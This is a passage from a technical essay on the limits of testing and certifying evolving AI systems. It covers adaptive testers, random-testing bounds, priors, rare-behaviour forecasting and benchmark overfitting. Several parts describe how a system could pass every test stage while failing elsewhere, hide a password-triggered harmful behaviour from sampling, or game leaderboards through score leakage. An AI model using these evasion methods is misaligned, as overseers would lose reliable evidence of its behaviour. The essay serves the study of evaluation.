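For a pointwise property, a scheme is faithful exactly when it is complete. A correct system behaves acceptably in every window, so a faithful scheme certifies it. Conversely, suppose a system S behaves acceptably in the window. Changing any correct system's answers in the window to match those of S gives another correct system. A complete scheme must certify this new system, and so must also certify S, because the two give the same answers in the window.

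By Theorem 9, for every faithful bounded scheme there is an evolving system that the scheme certifies at every stage, although no version of the system has the property. In the proof, version *t* behaves acceptably on the window O(*t*) and unacceptably everywhere else. Each window is finite, so every version fails on some input, but the scheme still certifies every version because it is faithful.

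The theorem also requires the update rule to be *semantically well-defined*, meaning that programs with the same behaviour must have successors with the same behaviour. This condition isn't verified in the proof, and the construction used there can violate it. For example, if the first three windows are {0}, {0} and {0, 1}, versions 0 and 1 behave identically, but their successors, versions 1 and 2, do not.

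A different construction avoids the problem if a program can judge the answers. Let version *t* copy a fixed correct system except on one request, *w*ₜ, where it fails. Each *w*ₜ lies outside O(*t*) and is higher than the previous version's failing request. The update turns any program into a new one that first searches for the old program's lowest failing request. If that request is *w*ₜ for some *t*, the new program behaves like version *t* + 1. If it is not any *w*ₜ, the new program gives some fixed answer. If the search never ends, the new program never answers. The new program's behaviour therefore depends only on the old one's, as the theorem requires.

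This kind of evasion works even against a scheme that isn't faithful, as long as the scheme would certify at least one system at every stage. A faulty system can copy the certified system's answers in the window and fail elsewhere. Only a scheme that would certify no system at some stage can avoid this.

### Eventually right on each input

Theorem 9 covers both fixed and growing windows, but different kinds of failure can persist under each. Suppose an evolving assistant passes every stage of T₀, T₁, T₂, …. Request 7 is in stage 7 and every later stage, so version 7 and all later versions handle it correctly. In general, every version from *w* onwards handles request *w* correctly, so at most *w* versions get it wrong.

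The assistant therefore eventually gets each request right and keeps getting it right from then on, but there may never be a version that gets all of them right. This is the distinction between pointwise and uniform convergence. It disappears if the assistant stops changing, because the final version must then get every request right.

A growing test sequence catches any failure that persists or recurs forever on the same request. A request outside a fixed window can fail in every version without the tester finding out.

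This guarantee depends on repeating the old tests. If the tester tries only request *t* on version *t*, an assistant can pass every stage while each version is wrong on every other request. Only version 7 of such an assistant handles request 7 correctly. Repeating the old tests raises the number of tests in the first 1,000 stages from 1,000 to 500,500.

The guarantee also depends on all future stages. After stage *t*, the tester knows only that version *t* is right on requests 0 to *t*. Version *t* + 1 may fail on any of them, and the tester will find this out only at the next stage.

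### When use runs ahead of the tests

Whether the assistant in Proposition 1 harms anyone depends on which requests users send to each version. If they send only requests 0 to *t* to version *t*, they never get a bad answer. If they always send request *t* + 1 to version *t*, they get only bad answers, although the next version would have answered each of those requests safely. Someone who always sends request 7 gets bad answers from versions 0 to 6 and good ones after that.

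Now suppose users draw their requests from a fixed distribution. If version *t* passes stage *t*, its failure rate is at most the probability of a request above *t*, and this falls to zero as *t* grows. The total number of failures depends on how quickly it falls. Take the assistant in Proposition 1, with one request sent to each version:

- If the probability that a request's number is at least *n* is 1/2ⁿ, the expected number of bad answers over all versions is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.
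- If that probability is 1/(*n* + 1), the expected number is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit. It is about 13.4 for the first million versions.

With a fixed window, a failure on one untested request can continue at the same rate forever.

For a chat assistant, numbering requests by length makes this bound useless in practice. Even if texts contain only letters and spaces, about 3 × 10⁸⁴ shorter ones come before a typical 60-character question. Testing common requests first would reduce the failure rate sooner. A developer could also block all untested requests so that use never goes beyond what has been tested, but the assistant could then never answer anything new.

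A system can also be in use before its tests finish. Gumbau Mezquita calls a system *unstalled* if a new version starts working before the verifier has finished checking it. If testing takes a day and a new version goes live every day, users always have a version whose tests are unfinished, however good those tests are.

### Testers who react to the answers

The windows in Theorem 9 are fixed in advance, whereas a good tester follows up suspicious answers, which can save tests. *Complexity of adaptive testing in scenarios defined extensionally* (Rodríguez, Rubio and Rubio, 2026) gives the example of a rover that should turn if an obstacle is near and brake if it is far. At a middle distance, the rover may do either, but not both at once.

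The tester considers three correct and ten faulty designs possible. A plan fixed in advance needs tests at all three distances, but a tester who starts with the middle distance and uses the result to choose the next test needs at most two. If the rover does nothing, or both turns and brakes, it is faulty. If it only turns, the tester tries the far distance next, and if it only brakes, the near distance. Even for deterministic systems, finding the shortest such plan is NP-complete.

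Theorem 9 still holds if the tester reacts to answers, provided it is deterministic. As with a frozen system, the counterexample comes from following the tester's path against a correct system *f*. Let version *t* give the same answers as *f* on the inputs that the tester would try on *f* at stage *t*, and fail everywhere else. The tester then gets the same answers as from *f* at every stage, so it makes the same choices even if it remembers all earlier results. A complete tester certifies *f*, so it also certifies every faulty version.

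Suppose the system should square numbers, and the tester starts with 2 and then tries the last output plus 1 each time. A correct system turns 2 into 4, so the tester tries 5, gets 25, tries 26 and gets 676. If the tester stops there, a system that squares only 2, 5 and 26 and returns −1 for everything else also passes.

### Tests that nobody can predict

Both constructions require knowing in advance which inputs the tester will try. A tester can rule this out by drawing the tests at random after the version is fixed. Suppose a version handles 1,000 predictable requests correctly but fails on the rest of a million possible requests. It has a 0.1% chance of passing one random test and a one-in-a-million chance of passing two. Random tests would therefore soon catch the systems in Gumbau Mezquita's proofs, which fail everywhere outside the window.

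A version that fails on one request in a million has a 99.9% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. The tester would need about 693,000 random tests for a 50% chance of finding the failure. The repaired construction for Theorem 9 produces versions of this kind.

If there are infinitely many possible requests, a system can be faulty in every version and still probably avoid detection forever. Suppose the tester draws *m* requests at each stage from a known distribution. Because the probabilities of all requests add up to 1, some are as close to zero as we like. Let version *t* fail only on a request whose probability is at most 0.01/(*m* · 2ᵗ⁺¹). The tester's chance of catching version *t* is then at most 0.01/2ᵗ⁺¹, and these chances add up to at most 1% over all versions. The system therefore has at least a 99% chance of passing every stage.

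But users are just as unlikely as the tester to run into these failures if they draw requests from the same distribution and send no more of them to each version. The danger is greater if their requests differ from the tests, or if an attacker searches for the failing request. To stay undetected, the failure must also keep moving to rarer requests. If the same request failed in every version and had a fixed, nonzero chance of being drawn, the tester would almost surely draw it eventually.

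The draw must also remain unknown until the version is fixed. If the tester publishes the random seed in advance, anyone can work out the tests, and the argument about deterministic testers applies again.

For a pointwise property and a deterministic system, the following table shows what each way of testing supports if the system passes.

| System and tests | After stage *t* | If the system passes every stage | What may still be wrong |
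|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, fixed test set | Right on the test set | Nothing more | Any other input, permanently |
| Frozen, growing test sequence | Right on inputs 0 to *t* | Right on every input | Any input above *t*, at every stage the tester can reach |
| Evolving, fixed window | Version *t* is right on the window | Every version is right on the window | The same outside input, in every version |
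| Evolving, one new input per stage, no retesting | Version *t* is right on input *t* | Each input is right in at least one version | Each input in all other versions |
| Evolving, growing test sequence | Version *t* is right on inputs 0 to *t* | Each input is right from some version on | Some input in every version |
| Evolving, fresh random tests | Version *t* probably does not fail on a large share of draws | Almost surely, no input that the tester can draw fails in every version | Rare inputs, which may differ from version to version |

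## What random tests say about the failure rate and future failures

A thousand random tests will usually miss a failure that affects one request in a million but almost certainly catch one that affects one request in a hundred. Random testing can therefore support an upper limit on the failure rate. This assumes that the assistant is frozen and that the tester draws each test independently from the distribution of real use. Software testers call that distribution the operational profile, and Walkinshaw and colleagues note that conclusions about reliability in use depend on an accurate profile.

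### The rule of three

The argument behind the PAC bound is simpler for a single system. If its failure rate is at least ε, it passes *n* independent tests with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ε*n*). To keep that probability at or below a chosen risk η, the tester needs

*n* ≥ ln(1/η) / ε.

For a risk η of 5%, ln(1/η) is ln 20, or just under 3, so *n* clean tests support a failure rate below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests (exactly 2,995).

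People describe this result as "95% confidence", which describes the testing method. If the failure rate were 0.1% or more, the assistant would have at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1%, because that probability also depends on how plausible each rate was before testing.

The number of possible requests does not appear in the formula, so the same 3,000 tests support the same limit whether users choose among a thousand requests or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes only about 6,900 tests instead of 3,000, but each tenfold reduction in the limit takes ten times as many tests. If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the limit rises to about 0.16%, and with two failures it is about 0.21%.

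A failure rate of 0.1% still means about 10,000 failures in ten million uses. To keep the chance of any failure in those uses to at most 5%, a developer needs a failure rate below about 5 × 10⁻⁹. Showing that the rate is this low takes about 600 million tests without a failure, or sixty tests for every use.

Similar tests and missed failures can weaken the result further. If 3,000 tests are made by rewording 300 requests ten times each, and the rewordings tend to fail together, they may be equivalent to only 300 independent tests, which support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate. If the judge who marks the answers overlooks half of the bad ones, 3,000 clean results support a limit of only 0.2%.

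### Predicting the next uses from two different priors

The rule of three puts an upper bound on the failure rate, but a developer may want to know the probability that the next *N* uses will all be free of failures. Calculating that probability requires a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each failure rate seemed before testing. Bayes' rule then updates the prior on the test results.

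One common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. Under this prior, the probability of *n* clean tests is the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ over all failure rates *p*, which is 1/(*n* + 1). The probability of *n* + *N* clean results is likewise 1/(*n* + *N* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next *N* uses are clean after *n* clean tests:

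(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *N* + 1).

After 3,000 clean tests, the next use is clean with probability 3,001/3,002. The next 3,000 uses are all clean with probability one half, and the next ten million with probability 0.03%. However many clean tests there were, the probability that all future uses are clean tends to zero as the number of future uses grows.

Now suppose the tester gives a probability of 1% to "the assistant never fails" and spreads the other 99% uniformly. An assistant that never fails passes 3,000 tests for certain, while the uniform part passes them with probability 1/3,001. After the tests, the probability of "never fails" is therefore

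0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/3,001) ≈ 97%.

The chance that the next ten million uses will have no failures is also about 97%. The two testers saw the same 3,000 results, and their initial opinions differed by only one percentage point.

The prior on the faulty systems matters just as much. Suppose a third tester also gives 1% to "never fails" but is sure that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, and spreads the other 99% evenly below that. This tester starts out more optimistic about the assistant than the second, but ends up with only a 3% probability that it never fails after it passes 3,000 tests. Most of the faulty systems this tester considers possible would often pass that many tests, so passing them is only weak evidence that the assistant never fails.

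| Prior | "Never fails" after 3,000 clean tests | Next 3,000 uses clean | Next ten million uses clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.03% |
| 1% on "never fails", 99% uniform from 0 to 100% | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| 1% on "never fails", 99% uniform from 0 to 0.1% | 3% | 54% | 3% |

The priors matter so much because 3,000 tests can hardly distinguish a failure rate of zero from a rate of one in a million. An assistant with a failure rate of one in a million has a 99.7% chance of passing all the tests, and is then almost certain to fail within ten million uses. The tests rule out high rates, but how the remaining probability is divided between zero and very low rates depends almost entirely on the prior.

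A proof or a very simple design could justify a substantial prior on "never fails". There is reason to doubt that a language model never fails, because it usually picks each word at random from a distribution that gives every possible next word a probability above zero. Unless the surrounding software cuts off the unlikely words, such a model has some chance of producing any text, including unacceptable text, though that chance may be far too small to matter.

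### Conservative priors

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that expert judgement will remain part of dependability assessments, because much of the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Few experts could honestly give a full prior over failure rates. In conservative Bayesian methods, the expert states only the part they are willing to defend, and the analyst makes the least favourable assumptions about the rest.

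Suppose the expert will say only that there is a 1% chance that the assistant never fails. For the claim "the rate is at most 0.1%", the least favourable prior puts the other 99% of the probability on failure rates just above 0.1%. A system with such a rate has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests, so confidence in the claim after 3,000 clean tests is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%. It reaches 95% after 7,536 clean tests, about two and a half times as many as under the rule of three.

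If the claim "the assistant never fails" starts with a probability of 1%, the least favourable prior puts the other 99% on a failure rate so low that the tests would almost never reveal it. The probability of perfection then stays at about 1%, however many tests the assistant passes. The probability of ten million clean uses after 3,000 clean tests also stays at about 1%, because the other 99% could be on a failure rate of one in a million. Anyone who wants a higher figure has to argue for it before testing. The doctoral thesis *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* is about the probability that a system never fails.

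### Ultra-high reliability

Aviation engineers faced these limits long before anyone tested language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the most often quoted requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. They point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, supporting 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 340,000 years.

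In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made a similar calculation for a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. On average, a tester would wait 1.14 million years for a failure when running one copy, and 114 years when running 10,000 copies.

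Butler and Finelli also considered whether debugging could shorten the required testing. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to the failures found and fixed so far, and extrapolates it to estimate the latest version's reliability. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after one fix to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to be reliable enough for a ten-hour mission at ten inputs per second, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years.

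Littlewood and Strigini explain that debugging slows down because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so fixing each of them improves the program less. In one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which most reliability growth models ignore.

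The limit depends on how fast the tests run compared with real use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the first failure appears after 16 days of testing on average, even at a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per ten hours. They add that testing cannot be sped up this way for flight control systems, which receive ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level, but also states that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

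Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run many copies at once. For a service that handles a billion requests a day, three billion tests take as much computing as three days of use. Judging three billion answers is harder than generating them. Even if all of them were acceptable, the tests would support a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per request, which still allows an average of one failure a day.

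Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, treats the aviation figure as an analogy, not a target for AI alignment, because alignment lacks base rates, well-defined ways of failing and stable conditions. Navaie also argues that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance, because the possible inputs are effectively unlimited. This rules out testing every input, but it doesn't prevent random tests from putting a limit on the failure rate. The lack of stable conditions is a more serious problem, because without a fixed distribution there is no single failure rate to estimate.

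### Checking the results while testing continues

The rule of three applies when the number of tests is fixed in advance. In practice, people look at results as they arrive, stop early if the results look good, and carry on if they don't. Suppose the failure rate is exactly 0.1%, so that 2,995 tests all pass with probability 5%. A tester who restarts the count after every failure will eventually get 2,995 passes in a row, after about 19,000 tests on average. If the tester stops there, anyone who saw only that final run would wrongly conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

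Ordinary confidence intervals have the same weakness. A 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time at any one sample size, but recomputing it as data accumulate adds more chances to miss. If the averages follow a normal distribution and the interval is computed at ten evenly spaced sample sizes, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 19%. That chance approaches 100% as the number of recomputations grows without limit.

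One fix is to treat testing as a series of bets. Suppose the tester wants to reject the claim that the failure rate is at least 0.1%, and starts with £1.

1. After each pass, multiply the stake by 0.9995/0.999, which is about 1.0005.
2. After each failure, halve the stake.
3. Reject the claim if the stake ever reaches £20.

If the rate is exactly 0.1%, the stake is multiplied on average by 0.999 × (0.9995/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.5 = 1, so the game is fair. If the rate is higher, the tester loses on average. A stake that cannot grow on average when the claim is true is called an *e-value*, where "e" stands for expectation.

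If the claim is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20. Suppose the tester stops as soon as the stake reaches £20. The average stake is still at most £1, and the cases that reach £20 contribute at least £20 times their probability to that average, so their probability is at most 1/20. Jean Ville proved this inequality in 1939. It covers all times at once, so the tester may check the stake after every result and stop whenever they like.

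With these bets, the stake reaches £20 after 5,987 tests without a failure. Each failure adds about 1,385 to the number of passes needed, but the tester doesn't have to start again. The rule of three corresponds to a bolder bet, which divides the stake by 0.999 after each pass. That stake reaches £20 after 2,995 tests without a failure, but a single failure reduces it to zero, and it can't recover.

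A *confidence sequence* extends this to a range of rates. The tester plays a separate game against each possible rate and crosses off a rate once the stake against it reaches £20. The true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever being among those crossed off. One way of betting averages over all rates as the uniform prior does, and after *n* clean tests its stake against the rate ε is

1 / ( (*n* + 1)(1 − ε)ⁿ ).

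For *n* = 3,000, this reaches 20 at ε ≈ 0.37%. Allowing the results to be checked at any time therefore raises the limit from 0.1% to 0.37%. Genin and Kelly's test also allows checking at any time.

Researchers in machine learning have used these methods to watch deployed models for rising error rates and to audit classifiers for fairness while data are still coming in. The methods also suit evaluations run by several groups in turn. If one laboratory's tests bring the stake to £4, a second laboratory can start from £4 with fresh random tests, even if it joined only because the first results looked promising. The second laboratory then needs to multiply the stake by five to reach £20.

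### Forecasting rare behaviour from the worst queries in a sample

All these methods use only whether each test passed or failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The same query can get different answers because a language model samples its words at random. A query with an elicitation probability of 1% and one with a probability of one in a billion will both usually pass a single test, but the first is a worse sign.

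Their method extrapolates from the sampled queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Suppose the highest probability is typically 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has halved for a tenfold increase in queries. If it keeps halving at this rate, the highest probability will be 10⁻² among 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ among 100,000. The method assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law in the number of queries, and it fits this law to the ten highest values in the sample.

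The justification for the power law comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of these values approaches one of three types. The power law follows if the type is Gumbel once the elicitation probabilities are put on a suitable scale. Jones and colleagues support the choice of Gumbel by analogy with the regular improvement of language models with more training, rather than deriving it from how the models work.

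The main experiment used 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. The forecasts extrapolated from the worst queries in samples of 100 to 1,000 to predict the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Over all settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to the whole sample, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extrapolation.

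Measuring the probability of a specific answer takes little compute because it can be calculated directly from the model's word probabilities, but counting all useful harmful answers requires repeated sampling. In a smaller experiment that used repeated sampling, with 10,000 queries, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. Jones and colleagues also generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, and forecast how often they would lead a model to choose answers such as seeking power in multiple-choice questions. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method.

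Small risks add up over many queries. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, even though no single query is especially dangerous. The forecasts therefore also cover this total risk.

The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the samples, while Jones and colleagues note that deployed models receive billions of queries a day. They expect the method to work at larger scales but did not test this, and they assumed that later queries come from the same distribution. The power law can also fail to hold beyond the sample. Suppose a model gives harmful answers whenever a query contains a certain password, and one query in a million does. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of not containing the password, and the fitted curve would then be the same whether or not the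 password existed.

### Estimating rare outputs from inside the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to estimate such probabilities from the network's internal calculations. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a small version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed eight kinds of random text, such as fragments of code or English words, to three transformers with one, two and four layers. For each kind, they chose 256 target words or word pieces that the model would pick next with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion samples, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, in which most of the targets would never have appeared.

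In *importance sampling*, a family of methods, the tester makes the rare case common in the tests and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose an assistant fails only on requests containing a word that occurs in one request in a million. The tester puts the word into half of the test requests, so each failure counts as 10⁻⁶/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ of a failure. If 300 out of 1,000 such tests fail, the estimated failure rate is 0.3 × 2 × 10⁻⁶, or 6 × 10⁻⁷. With ordinary sampling, the tester would need more than a million tests, on average, to see one failure. But the tester has to find the word first. Wu and Hilton guided the search with the network's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output.

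Their other approach needs no example of the rare output. It splits the network's final internal state into two parts that are uncorrelated across the samples, treats them as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. In the experiments, importance sampling did better than this approach, and both did better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in this approach because some triggers are practically impossible to find. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen value of the hash function SHA-256, for example, but treating the function as random gives a good estimate of how often that value occurs.

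The experiments covered single-word outputs, chosen without randomness, on inputs whose words were independent of one another, but real concerns involve long answers and sequences of actions. The scoring also corrected each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would have those probabilities in a real deployment. They propose a score that needs no such correction, even when a method returns an estimate of zero.

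Parulekar and Liu also find that treating uncorrelated parts as independent tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. For example, suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y is X². X and Y are uncorrelated, but Y can't be 1 when X is 0. Treating them as independent gives that combination a probability of 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9.

Their alternative estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If a score exceeds a first level in 10% of cases, a second level in 10% of those, and so on, the probability of exceeding the sixth level is one in a million. No stage has to estimate a probability below 10%. The method works on internal states and generates new ones at each stage from a fitted distribution, so its accuracy depends on how well that distribution matches the real one. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, it beat the independence method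 on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the independence method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

ARC's follow-up, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), avoids sampling. Its method starts with a mathematical description of the input distribution and approximates how each layer of a network transforms it. The researchers tested it on MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of feedforward network) with four hidden layers of 256 units, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, ordinary sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below 1 in 5,695. The new method had an error below 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower than that threshold.

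These networks had random weights and no training. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method starts from a normal distribution and tracks the simplest departures from it, whereas training can make particular complicated departures important. ARC's next goal is to handle trained networks, which it expects to be much harder.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of what such knowledge could achieve. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸, which is far too small to measure directly by sampling. This estimate is valid only if the conditions are independent. If a common cause produces all three at once with a probability of 10⁻⁹, the catastrophe is at least a billion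 times more likely than the estimate, and three million samples have only a 0.3% chance of including such a case. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to building critical systems that rely on several separately written programs failing independently. Experiments cannot confirm independence at such low rates, so ARC wants to establish it from the structure of the network.

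## What happens when the system learns from the tests it is judged by

Suppose a developer puts 3,000 random requests to an assistant whose failure rate is 1%, and finds 30 failures. The developer retrains the assistant on good answers to those 30 requests and runs the same tests again. If the new version has memorised the 30 answers and otherwise behaves as before, it passes all 3,000. By the rule of three, this result would support a failure rate below 0.1%, but the rate on new requests is still about 1%. The rule doesn't apply because the developer trained the new version on some of the requests used to test it.

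A system can learn from its tests even if nobody trains it on them. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that changing a model after seeing its score makes the model depend on the test data. The score can then keep rising while the model gets no better at anything else, which is called *overfitting* to the test set.

### How scores give away the answers

Suppose a test has four yes/no questions and a competitor sees only the total score. The competitor answers "yes" to everything and gets two right. Changing only the first answer to "no" lowers the score to one, so the first answer is "yes". Changing only the second or only the third raises the score to three, so both are "no". Since two of the four answers are "yes", the fourth must be "yes". The competitor can now score 100% without having read the questions.

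Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a more efficient attack on large tests:

1. Submit *k* lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that got at least half the answers right.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

With 10,000 questions and 1,000 lists, about 500 lists remain, and on average they are right on about 50.4% of the questions. The majority vote combines their small advantages and gets about 57% right. If the lists also cover questions that don't count towards the score, the vote is right on only about half of those.

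### Choosing in advance and choosing adaptively

If the developer fixes *k* systems before anyone draws the *n* test items, the scores are fairly reliable. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one system's score is wrong by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²*n*), so the chance that any of the *k* scores is that far off is at most 2*k* e^(−2ε²*n*). For 1,000 systems and 10,000 items, the chance that any score is off by more than about 0.023 is at most 5%. The error bound scales roughly as √(ln *k* / *n*).

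If the developer chooses each system after seeing the earlier scores, the choice is *adaptive*, and counting the *k* submitted systems is no longer enough. The argument has to cover every system the developer would have submitted if the scores had come out differently. A score on *n* items has *n* + 1 possible values, so *k* scores can come out in up to (*n* + 1)ᵏ ways. The logarithm of this number, *k* ln(*n* + 1), grows in proportion to *k* instead of ln *k*. Blum and Hardt's attack exploits adaptive choice to produce an error of order √(*k*/*n*).

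| Systems tested on 10,000 items | Chosen in advance, √(ln *k* / *n*) | Chosen adaptively, √(*k*/*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.026 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 1.00 |

These figures leave out constant factors, and the attack with 1,000 lists inflated the score by about 0.07, not 0.32. But the second column hardly changes as *k* grows, while the third keeps rising. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, points out that the guarantee gives no useful bound once *k* reaches *n*.

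A tester could avoid the problem by using fresh items for every version, but 10,000 items divided among 1,000 versions would give only ten items per version. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to reuse a test set while revealing less about it.

### The reusable holdout

A *holdout set* is data that a developer sets aside for testing. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose putting a program called Thresholdout between the developer and this data. When the developer asks how accurate a model is, the program does the following:

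1. It compares the model's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as four percentage points, it reports the training accuracy. The developer learns only that the two are close.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the holdout accuracy with some random noise added, and subtracts one from an "overfitting budget".
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

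The program also adds noise to the threshold, so no single holdout item has much influence on the answers. The number of questions it can answer safely grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of times the developer overfits grows more slowly than the square of that size.

Dwork and colleagues tried this on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no model could be more than 50% accurate on new data. An analyst picked attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a model. On an ordinary holdout set, this model appeared to be more than 63% accurate, while Thresholdout's estimates stayed close to the true accuracy. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes were related to the label, the analyst could still find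 a good model.

The experiments used a lower threshold than the proof requires, so the formal guarantee did not cover them. When the budget runs out, the developer needs new data.

### The Ladder

In a competition, people mostly want to know the best score so far. Blum and Hardt's Ladder reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the best score is 70% and the margin is one point, a submission that scores 70.6% gets the reply "70%", and one that scores 71.4% gets "71%", because new scores are rounded to the nearest point.

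A score can improve by a margin of η only about 1/η times between 0 and 100%, so far fewer sequences of replies are possible than with ordinary scores. A smaller margin gives more precise scores but reveals more. With the best margin, the possible error is of order (ln(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), or about 0.12 for 1,000 submissions and 10,000 items, again ignoring constants. This is larger than the error for systems chosen in advance but much smaller than 0.32.

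The Ladder also weakens the attack with random lists. The first list always sets a record, the second has about a one-in-two chance of setting one, the third about one in three, and so on. Among 1,000 lists, the attacker can expect 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5 records, instead of 500 useful lists. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions from a competition on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own method, although little overfitting had occurred in that competition.

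*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses an even stricter version that reveals only whether a submission is a new best. Suppose it allows 50 submissions and stops after seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 in 13,983,816 ways. With 5,000 test items, this count limits the error to at most 4.7 percentage points for all seven improvements at once, with 95% confidence.

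The Ladder protects less well if competitors can open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee that requires test data in proportion to the number of accounts.

Another difficulty arises when models can be ranked by more than one criterion. Suppose three models are submitted in turn, with error rates of 10% on coding and 90% on translation, 40% on both, and 90% on coding and 10% on translation. The second beats the first if both tasks count equally, and the third beats both if only translation counts. All three therefore set a record on some ranking, and each record reveals something about the test set. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that this protection disappears even if the number of criteria grows only like ln *k*. For a fixed accuracy, the test set must then grow in proportion to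 √*k*, whatever method the organiser uses to report results. With a fixed number of criteria, growth in proportion to ln *k* is enough.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks. Their attack created random "routers", which send each question to one of two models, and combined the most promising ones by majority vote. On average, the final router came first on the reused questions in 95% of trials when the leaderboard showed results for each task, and in 49% when it showed only new overall records. It never came first on held-out questions. They leave open how often ordinary development causes such false wins.

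### Private test sets

Kaggle divides its test data into two parts. One determines the public ranking during a competition. The other determines the final ranking, and competitors get no feedback from it until submissions close.

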